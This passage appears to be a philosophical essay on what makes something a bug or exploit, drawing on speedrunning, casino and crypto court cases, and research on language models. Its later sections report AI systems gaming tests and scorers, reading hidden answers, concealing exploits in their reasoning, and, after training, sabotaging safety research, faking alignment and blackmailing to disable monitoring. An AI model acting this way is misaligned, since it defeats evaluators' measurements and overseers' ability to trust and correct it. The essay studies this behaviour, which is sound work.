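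This view implies that there are no bugs where nobody intended anything. A cuckoo chick grows up in a reed warbler's nest, and the warbler feeds it as if it were her own. The chick benefits from the warbler's habit much as the boat benefits from the reappearing targets. But nobody designed the warbler to feed only her own young, so on this view the chick is not exploiting a bug.

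## Whether the code or the users' practice decides what is a bug

On the intention view, the designer decides what counts as a bug. On one rival view, the rules of a system are whatever its code carries out, so anything a player manages to do is a property of the system. On the other, the people who use the system decide which of its oddities are faults. Video game players have argued over both rival views for years, and courts have since heard the same arguments in cases where people used a fault to make money.

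### Rules that nobody can break

In *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, Rainforest Scully-Blaker divides the rules of a video game into implicit and explicit ones. The implicit rules are what players assume, such as that nobody can walk through a wall, and the explicit rules are the code. A player who finds a spot where her character slips through the wall has broken an implicit rule, but she can't have broken an explicit one, because the code allowed the move.

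On this view, the Q\*bert cartridge is a flawless copy of Q\*bert-prime, the invented game in which the player doesn't lose a life by making the leap. Anyone can discover its rules by running the program, without asking Hampton what he intended. The view also resolves Kripke's puzzle about the adding machine, because the correct description of a machine is always the one on which it works perfectly. But it also implies that no program has ever had a bug, so the programmer who wanted 12 and got 7 has nothing to fix.

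Martin Ricksand, writing in *Game Studies*, doubts that Scully-Blaker's distinction holds up. If the implicit rules are what the average player assumes, we need to know which players to average. If we average the people playing now, the implicit rules will change as the players do. Ricksand also points to cheat codes, the secret inputs that programmers build in so that players can skip levels or make a character invincible. Players who race through games reject cheat codes in every kind of race, but if the code alone set the rules, they should accept them, because these inputs are part of the code.

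*Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) discusses a more basic objection from the philosopher Jason Holt. He argues that a rule nobody can break is a regularity, like a law of nature, and not one of the rules that make something a game. A chess player could move a rook diagonally but chooses not to, whereas a video game player has no such choice about what the code makes impossible.

Hemmingsen accepts the comparison and builds his own account on it. He holds that code is law in the way gravity is. Dick Fosbury broke no rule when he started going over the high-jump bar in a new way, because he had only found a better use for the laws of physics. Hemmingsen thinks a player who slips through a wall has made the same sort of discovery. It looks more like cheating because a game's physics is much looser than real physics, which gives a rugby player no way to cross the field in a single step.

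If code is physics, it determines what players can do but not what they are permitted to do. Even the claim about what they can do needs qualifying, because players can also rewrite the program, and in one sense the code "allows" that too. Hemmingsen excludes rewriting by comparing it to tearing pages out of a book, as opposed to reading the chapters in any order. This distinction is less clear for games than for books. In Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, players found a glitch that lets them control the pointer that determines which code the game runs next. They use it to skip to the closing credits, in effect reprogramming the game without changing a byte of the program's text.

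### How speedrunners decide

Speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, found that glitch. Hemmingsen calls speedrunning a metagame, meaning that players add their own goals and rules to an existing game. The most common goals are "Any%", which means reaching the ending by any route, and "100%", which usually means collecting every optional item on the way. Each game's community ranks runs with and without glitches separately, and treats the glitched ranking as the standard one.

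The Vice City glitch cut the Any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, a "wrong warp" that sends the player from an early part of the game to the end cut the record from 46 minutes to 21. MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning* laments that this one trick skipped more than 12 years of runners' discoveries. The runners banned neither glitch. They kept the record and opened a second category for people who preferred the old route, much as swimmers kept a separate event for breaststroke after the front crawl took over freestyle.

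So the same trick is good play on one leaderboard and voids a run on another, although the code and the programmers' intentions are the same in both. Of the code, intention and practice views, only the practice view can explain the difference. "Glitchless" categories show how much the players decide. Hemmingsen knows of none that excludes every glitch, or even most of them. Runners exclude the ones that would spoil a challenge they enjoy. When he wrote, the record in the "No Major Glitches" category of Morrowind was 4 minutes and 56 seconds, although the role-playing game has nearly 450 quests.

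Even in glitched categories, runners forbid modified consoles and code, recordings spliced from several attempts, and programs that display the contents of the game's memory. They also forbid tilting the cartridge in its slot, which can produce helpful glitches in Ocarina of Time.

| What the player does | Programmers intended it | Leaves the code as it is | Runners accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips through a wall by a glitch | No | Yes | In glitched categories |
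| Tilts the cartridge | No | Yes | No |
| Enters a built-in cheat code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edits the program to remove the wall | No | No | No |

Cheat codes are the hardest case to explain. Hemmingsen's explanation is that speedrunners ban them because they want above all to subvert what the programmers had in mind, and a cheat code does what its programmers wanted. Ease alone doesn't explain the ban, because runners allow glitches that also make a run easier. Runners of Ocarina of Time use a glitch that makes the hero practically invincible, while runners of Grand Theft Auto IV may not dial the secret telephone number that restores their health. In Sonic the Hedgehog, they may use a glitch to jump from near the start of a level to its end, but not the code for choosing a level.

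If Hemmingsen is right about cheat codes, runners have to find out what the programmers intended before they can apply their own rule, even though he says that programmers have no authority over speedrunning. Runners do ignore programmers' decisions. When a company releases an update that removes a glitch, a community that dislikes the change requires everyone to play the older version. But if someone discovered a note in which Hampton explained that he had put the uncounted death into Q\*bert as a secret reward for skilful players, runners might have to treat the leap as a cheat code, although it would work as before. Hemmingsen remarks in a footnote that an intended glitch is arguably more of a cheat than a true glitch.

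The practice view is therefore better at explaining what players may do than what a bug is. Speedrunners who routinely use a glitch still call it a glitch. They also disagree about what the word means, and Ricksand blames its vague definition for much of the confusion and debate among them. Where a community has not agreed, its practice can't settle what counts as a glitch.

### Why golfers don't carry the ball to the hole

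Casual players often say that speedrunners are not really playing the game. Bernard Suits put this complaint in philosophical form in *The Grasshopper*, his book on what games are. A golfer wants the ball to end up in the hole. She could drop it in by hand, but she hits it with a club from a long way off because otherwise she would not be playing golf. Suits calls the ball being in the hole the *pre-lusory goal*, a goal we can describe without mentioning the game. The less efficient means that players permit themselves are the *lusory means*. Accepting them for the sake of the game is the *lusory attitude*.

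On this account, a woman who drops the ball in the hole by hand has not played golf, so she has not won. Whether she acted sensibly depends on her goal. Her method was effective if she only wanted the ball in the hole, but it defeated her purpose if she wanted to win at golf, because winning is defined by the means she skipped. The leap would likewise defeat the purpose of a player who wants to beat Q\*bert as its makers intended.

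Suits also distinguishes the cheat, who pursues the goal of a game but ignores its rules, from the trifler, who follows the rules but doesn't pursue the goal. The CoastRunners boat looks like a trifler, because it breaks no rules of the race but never tries to win. A Q\*bert player who leaps for points looks more like a cheat, provided that "a fall costs a life" is a rule and not just a description of what usually happens.

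Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners still accept lusory means, even when they allow any glitch. The efficient way to reach the closing credits would be to alter the program so that it loads them at once, but runners use the controller. They replace the designers' obstacles with others that they find more interesting. Some of their tricks require pressing a button within about a thirtieth of a second, and a runner called darbian estimates that he has finished Super Mario Bros. in fewer than 2 percent of his 14,000 attempts.

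This defence is hard to extend to the Freiburg network. The network also used only the joystick, but it had no other way to act. Someone accepts an inefficient means only if she could have used a better one, so we can't infer the network's attitude to the game from its use of the joystick.

### A fault that became a feature

Players can also change what the designers want. By the usual account, a developer testing Capcom's 1991 fighting game Street Fighter II noticed that a player with very good timing could land a second blow before the opponent had recovered from the first. Nobody had planned this, but Capcom left it in because it seemed too difficult to matter. Players learned to string blows together into long combinations, or combos. A later version of the game counted the hits on the screen and awarded points for them, and combos became a standard part of fighting games.

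On the code view, combos were a property of the game from the day it went on sale, so their status never changed. The intention view requires a moment when they stopped being a fault. That could be the decision to leave the extra blow in, but leaving something alone because it hardly matters is barely an intention. It could also be the release of the later version with the counter, but by then people had been playing for combos for some time and would probably have called a version without them broken. The practice view fits best, because players made the extra blow part of the game by building their play around it.

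In *Glitches as Fictional (Mis)Communication*, Nele Van de Mosselaer and Nathan Wildman (2019) instead approach glitches through the philosophy of fiction. A game's makers use images and sounds to tell the player what is happening in an imaginary world, and what Van de Mosselaer and Wildman call a mechanism glitch distorts that communication. If a knight sinks to his waist in a stone floor, the player ignores what she sees, as a theatregoer ignores a stagehand who has wandered into view. She doesn't conclude that the floor is soft in the story.

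Not everything that looks like a glitch works this way. Developers sometimes fake one, for instance by making a horror game appear to crash. Van de Mosselaer and Wildman call this a pseudo glitch. The player takes it for a failure of communication until she plays on and realises that the developers intended it. Van de Mosselaer and Wildman also describe generative glitches, which don't distort the communication and which players see as adding something to the fiction. If a programming error produced a scrambled monster and players came to speak of it as one of the creatures in the game's world, it would be a generative glitch.

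This account depends on both developers and players. The developers' intention distinguishes a fake crash from a real one, and the scrambled monster is part of the story because players treat it that way. The account addresses what happens in the story, which is a separate question from the one about points. A player can decide that Q\*bert died in the story when he leapt off the pyramid, and that the game failed to show it, and still be glad of the extra score.

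### The Game King machines

When people exploit a fault for money, their motive is clear, and the dispute is over whether they were allowed to do it. John Kane played a lot of video poker and, according to the law firm Orrick (2013), discovered a software bug just by playing. The bug was in International Game Technology's Game King machines. A player who pushed the right sequence of buttons could multiply a jackpot he had already won. For example, if the bug turned a $1,000 win into a $10,000 one, the casino would pay $9,000 more than the hand had earned.

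*Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (Laboratorium, 2013) recounts how Kane and another player, Andre Nestor, used the bug to take hundreds of thousands of dollars from casinos in Nevada and Pennsylvania. In January 2011 federal prosecutors charged each of them with computer fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception.

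The computer fraud charge rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed to deal with hacking. It covers anyone who gets information from a protected computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding his authorised access. The casinos had plainly authorised Kane to use the machines. According to Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013), the prosecutors had to show that he exceeded his authorised access when he used the bug. The defence argued that the men had only pushed buttons any player was entitled to push.

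Each view of bugs suggests a reading of the statute. If the code sets the limits of authorisation, Kane stayed within them, because the machine accepted every button he pressed and paid him. But this reading would make it very hard to convict any hacker, since every successful break-in consists of inputs that a computer accepted. If the casino's intention sets the limits, Kane exceeded them as soon as he used a sequence that he knew the casino would never have agreed to. That reading would make a criminal of anyone who used a computer in a way its owner disliked. According to Laboratorium, the difficulty of this case shows why all cases under the statute are hard.

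The case ended without a trial verdict on whether a player may use a bug. It turned on the words "exceeds authorized access". After a long dispute over whether the statute applied, the prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the hacking counts, as Card Player's *Hacking Charges Dropped Against Two Men Who Allegedly Exploited Bug* reported. That left the conspiracy charge, with a trial due in August 2013. Ifrah Law's *Taking Advantage of a Video Poker Glitch Can Land you in Jail* (2013) reports that in November the prosecutors moved to dismiss the indictment itself.

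### Borrowing from Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg took far more money, about $110 million, from Mango Markets, a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange that ran almost entirely on code. Programs called smart contracts carried out its trades and loans automatically. Users could borrow against the value of their positions on the platform, with no other security. These positions included perpetual futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the price of a token, in this case Mango's own token, MNGO.

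The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes what he did in October 2022. He opened two accounts and took opposite sides of a bet on the MNGO token, so that one account would gain if the price rose and the other if it fell. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which pushed up its price, and borrowed against the account that had gained. When he sold the tokens, the price dropped, and he borrowed against the other account. In the end he had borrowed effectively everything on the platform.

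An example with invented numbers shows where the money came from. Suppose the bet covers 100 million tokens at 5 cents each, and the trader drives the price up to 50 cents. One account is $45 million up and the other $45 million down, so together they are worth no more than before. But the platform values each account separately. If it lends half of the paper gain, the trader can withdraw $22.5 million and never repay it. When the price falls again, the account no longer covers the loan, and the platform has nothing else to claim.

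Four days later, Eisenberg wrote on Twitter that he had used a "highly profitable trading strategy" consisting of "legal open market actions". He later returned over $67 million, according to Godfrey's *Mango Markets Hacker Avraham Eisenberg's Fraud Charges Dismissed*. At his trial in 2024, his lawyers argued that he had broken no law because Mango Markets allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Supporters of such arguments in the cryptocurrency world say that "code is law", meaning that people may do whatever the software allows. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

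### What the judge decided

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions, on grounds that had little to do with the slogan. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the prosecutors' links to New York were a vendor with staff in Manhattan and an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge held that neither link involved conduct essential to the crimes. The ruling left the government free to consider new charges on those two counts, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted.

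On wire fraud, the judge went further and acquitted Eisenberg. Venue was again a problem, but prosecutors had also failed to prove a false statement, which the offence requires. They argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was sound. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and that nothing showed its borrow function carried a duty to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and it could equally have been "access collateral". Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the platform measured its value automatically.

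In this part of the ruling, the judge treated the code as evidence of what Eisenberg had told the platform, not as permission for what he did. The code did not help him on the manipulation charges, and the judge found that he had manipulated the price of MNGO. WilmerHale points out that what a platform's code makes possible can shape what its users may expect from one another there, but that the court did not consider this relevant to trades on other exchanges. Mondaq's *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned On Appeal* (the ruling was in fact the trial judge's, not an appeal) also concludes that the judge did not necessarily endorse "code is law".

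In an appeal brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They added that, under Mango's user guide, borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also denied that the smart contracts made the case special, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and people could change or pause Mango's code and did so after Eisenberg's trades.

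This argument relies on users' practice. The prosecutors say that a court should read the word "borrow" on a button as users do, drawing on what they already know about borrowing. This is a good point about ordinary speech, but everyone on Mango could also see that the only security for a loan was the position behind it, so it is less clear what lenders there had been led to expect.

### The "spirit" of a system

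The acquittal has influenced another case. In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. The brothers' victims ran "sandwich" bots, programs that detect a pending purchase, buy just before it and sell just after. The brothers placed trades as bait, used a flaw in a piece of Ethereum software to see the bots' supposedly private transactions, and substituted others that left the bots' operators with the losses.

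After a jury failed to agree, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026, relying expressly on Subramanian's ruling. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she held that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud, so the designers' intention was not enough to convict. She also held that traders' private expectations of such a system are not a promise by anyone else. But she did not adopt "code is law". Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her as saying that she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke some law that prosecutors had not charged.

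Ten days after Clarke's decision, Steptoe still treated the Eisenberg acquittal as standing and mentioned no ruling on the government's appeal. If the appeal succeeds, her reasoning will lose some of its support. Both judges asked what the wire fraud statute requires, and neither had to decide whether the weakness was a bug.

Clarke's comparison with ordinary markets resembles Hemmingsen's distinction between physics and rules. In "spoofing", a trader places orders that he means to cancel, to create a false impression of demand. This can be fraud because regulated exchanges have rules against it, so placing an order there implies that it is genuine. Clarke found that the evidence about Ethereum described how the software worked and did not set rules of conduct. Steptoe suggests that binding terms of use might have brought the brothers' trades closer to spoofing. If so, the operators of a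 trading system could change the legal status of an exploit by publishing a rule against it, without changing the code.

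## Language models that can say an exploit is unintended

The operators of a trading system can publish a rule against an exploit, but the rule only works on traders who can read it. The Q\*bert network couldn't have read such a rule, because nothing in its input or output could refer to what Hampton wanted. A language model learns from human writing, including a great deal about what programmers want and what people call cheating, so anyone can ask it whether the designer intended a trick.

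On the intention view of bugs, a model that can work out the designer's wishes can identify a bug from the same evidence as a person can. This ability also matters to whether using an exploit is rational, because the model can't be excused for not knowing what its designer wanted. The agent that was unsure of its designer's aim had a reason to decline an exploit once it learned that she disapproved. If a model is almost certain that its designer would object and uses the exploit anyway, either it gives her wishes little weight or its choices don't depend on what it knows about them.

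### What o3 answered

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes such cases, most of them involving OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. It wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring code had already worked out, and so seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan would "adhere to the user's intention in this task", and it answered "no" every time.

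On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits did fit the user's intention. METR suggests that a model might reject cheating in general but still treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, the model has misjudged what the user wants on those tasks, and better information might change its behavior.

METR found the behaviour in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, but those tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them. METR's detection methods were crude, so the true rates may be higher.

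METR tested whether o3 only needed clearer instructions by adding different instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

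METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners boat, whose program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played. It also compares o3 with people who tried the same tasks and earned money for high scores. They could have cheated too, but METR knows of only one who did so in the way the models do. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

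METR came close to applying to o3 Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of whether an agent would want to change its behaviour after an explanation. What o3 said about the fast program suggests that it would, but what it did after METR told it not to cheat suggests that it would not.

### One model, three scores

Anyone who measures a model's ability also has to decide how to treat its exploits. METR (2026) faced this decision in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR records how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. On METR's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. In some runs, for example, it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

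| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The model did the same things in each row, yet the last estimate is at least 24 times the first. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may make the first figure too low, because a model scores nothing on a task that it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

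METR turned to other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR defines cheating on its tasks as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. Somebody therefore has to decide what was a bug and which constraints a solver should have expected. METR had already found in 2025 that this could be difficult. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it assumed were available but that didn't exist. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training, though it said it was unclear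 whether o3 had really cheated. On another task, models used operations that the instructions prohibited. METR left that task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule for a better score or forgotten it.

A time horizon is supposed to describe what a model can do, but it also depends on what the task was for, because a task is partly defined by what its author wants. Getting a program to pass a set of tests and writing a program that works are different tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol may be much better at the first.

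### The effect of permission

How people classify an exploit may also affect what a model learns from it. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that could be passed without solving the problem. Models that learned to exploit the tasks also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They sabotaged AI safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe the study and repeat part of it in *Shallow Beliefs*.

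The group then tried several remedies. The most reliable, called *inoculation prompting*, was to state in the model's instructions during training that the exploits were acceptable. Models trained this way still exploited the tasks but did not develop the other misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with the model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct program would fail. In one condition, the instructions gave permission to exploit the tests by saying, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Each trained model received a misalignment score, the average of ten measures, including how often it used blackmail to keep a monitoring system out of use and how often it framed a human colleague. In five training runs without permission, the models that learned to exploit the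 tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to exploit them with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit anything.

The permission changed no probability and no reward, so the standard equation gives the same best policy with or without it. Yet the trained models behaved differently in situations that had nothing to do with coding tests. The relabelling argument still holds, because it concerns which policy earns the most reward, not what else a network learns along with that policy. But a designer can no longer assume that it makes no difference whether she calls something an exploit.

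According to *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), training doesn't have to make unwanted behaviour the model's default if the instructions already ask for it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a model learns "I cheat" in one case and "I do what I'm allowed to do" in the other. On this account, the instructions have to explain the behaviour but don't have to permit it. An experiment by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the same main title, supports this. They trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This gave no permission for anything, but afterwards the models behaved well under ordinary instructions. The bad behaviour was still easy to bring out, for example by telling the model that it was evil.

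In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. The model behaved well on standard tests. But when they repeated the training instruction, about 12 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own trivia answers, and about 22 percent if it had trained on another model's. After training on another model's answers, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could set off the misbehaviour. A model that had learned what it was allowed to do should not confuse an instruction with its opposite, so this one seems to have learned partly from the wording.

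This objection is weaker against Anthropic's result. Dubiński and colleagues presume that Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, and those models also reasoned before answering. In the trivia experiments, each of these conditions reduced the hidden misbehaviour, but neither removed it. Satvik Golechha and colleagues challenge the result more directly. They found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge.

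Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the permissive view before its training on the coding tasks, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model's answers then became more favourable to reward hacking, even when someone argued against it, and less critical of its own exploits. But after it learned to exploit the tests, its misalignment scores over four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of models not trained on the documents.

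Jose and Stastny suggest that initial training had led the model to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the documents changed its statements about cheating without removing this association. When they used similar documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and a preference for judging acts by their consequences, the later training brought out that preference. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and companies may train on far more material.

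There is fairly good evidence that how instructions frame an exploit can affect what else a model learns from using it. There is weaker evidence that the model learns a judgment of its own conduct, and any such judgment may differ from the one it gives when asked.

### Language models in the old gridworlds

Some of the best-known exploits come from programs without language, but language models can be tested in the same environments. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the small grids of Leike and colleagues into text. One is the garden with the bucket. Another is a boat race in which an agent should travel round a circuit. It earns reward for entering certain squares in the right direction, but can collect that reward by stepping on and off a single square. As before, a hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

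| Task | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Tomatoes | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In the boat race, the two scores use different scales, so only the comparison between models is informative. In a run that Çağatan and Zhao examine closely, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares. It described this in its written reasoning and carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

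Çağatan and Zhao call the back-and-forth movement an exploit, and it resembles the laps of the CoastRunners boat. But GPT-5-mini, which moved this way, earned less than half the observed reward of the model that went round the circuit, so even an agent that cared only about reward should not have copied it. The instructions also mentioned neither the goal nor the rewards, so GPT-5-mini can hardly have been stepping back and forth in order to earn points.

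Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing goal was the problem by telling a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This was still well below the score of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had received no such instruction, so they concluded that vague instructions were not the main cause. However, the instructed model's observed reward also rose, from −19.94 to 6.82. If it had been sacrificing the goal for reward, its reward should have fallen when it began to pursue the goal. It seems more likely that it was simply playing badly.

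Poor understanding can also look like good behaviour. In another grid, a square may switch the agent off, and the designers don't want it to resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score there because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen models on the observed reward. Before training, these models had poor observed and hidden scores in the boat race. The two largest then learned to step back and forth, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. The model that completed laps had earned an observed reward of about 24, so an agent interested only in reward would have had little reason to prefer one course over the other. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that the models found the back-and-forth movement at once, and training strengthened it before they had tried a full lap.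 More detailed feedback did not help in the two other grids where the researchers tried it. The largest model's run in the boat race stopped before training had settled, so its final behaviour is less certain.

### Why a model might do what it disowns

When o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention, it may have known what the user wanted but cared more about the score. It would then be like the Q\*bert player who agrees that the leap is a bug but keeps leaping because she wants points, and its exploit would be a sensible means to its end. This account fits the findings that o3 wrote code to suit the particular scorer it faced and exploited tasks more often when it could read the scoring function.

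METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so an agent that wanted reward for itself would have gained nothing by cheating, unless it believed it was still in training. Cheating would still have served an agent that wanted a high score on whatever task it faced. METR treats the exploits as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating brought reward, and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks.

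Alternatively, o3 may have been repeating habits that training had rewarded. This would explain why it searched for answers that did not exist, and why telling it not to cheat had so little effect. Models seem to acquire such habits easily. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained language models on examples from another model. Even when only 1 percent of the examples contained exploits, the models picked up the behaviour, and it came back during later reinforcement learning.

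A simple habit can't explain code tailored to a new scorer. But a habit can be general, such as looking for a way to satisfy the test before trying to solve the problem, and a habit that is general and flexible enough is hard to distinguish from a goal. If o3 had only a habit, its exploits were neither rational nor irrational, like moves read from a lookup table.

A third possibility is that what a model says about exploits and what it does when writing code come from largely separate processes. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on coding tasks with tests that a broken program could pass. After training, one model could still identify the exploits as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. In a version of the experiment where the instructions didn't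 mention exploits, two models hid or disguised nearly all of their exploits in their written reasoning, and the other two hid or disguised about 30 percent.

If the processes are separate, o3's ten answers of "no" show that it can classify an exploit, but they are little evidence of what it was pursuing when it wrote the program. Philosophers call it weakness of will when a person sincerely judges that she ought not to do something and does it anyway, and they commonly consider this irrational. o3 would be irrational in this way only if its "no" expressed something it cared about. If it was merely answering a question about users correctly, it had no conflict to resolve.

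o3 itself fits this third explanation less well than the models that Hu and colleagues trained. OpenAI used a METR classifier to search the private reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's queries to o3. In the cases the classifier flagged, the reasoning discussed the exploit in much the same way as o3's visible output did. So the plan was there in words before o3 carried it out, although a model can describe a plan without judging it.

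Hu and colleagues also found that instructions against exploits delayed and reduced them in training but did not prevent them. This suggests that the exploits don't come from a habit that instructions can't affect, or from a model that gives no weight to what its designers want. The model may give their wishes some weight but usually not enough, or it may have a habit that the right instructions can weaken.

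Sometimes a model may not recognise the exploit. Hu and colleagues showed untrained agents ten examples of another agent's code and asked them to write their own for a different problem. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in about 85 percent of its programs when it looked like ordinary testing equipment, and in about 19 percent when it looked unrelated to the problem. GPT-5.5 used either exploit in less than 1 percent of its programs. The difference between Claude's two rates suggests that some of the copying came from mistaking an exploit for good practice, which would be a false belief rather than disregard for the designer's wishes.

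Hu and colleagues also had coding agents review their own programs before submitting them, and the agents submitted fewer exploits. A model that knew its exploits were unwanted and didn't care would have had little reason to remove them, unless it cared more about doing the review properly. The result is easier to explain if the model can recognise an exploit but often doesn't do so while writing code.
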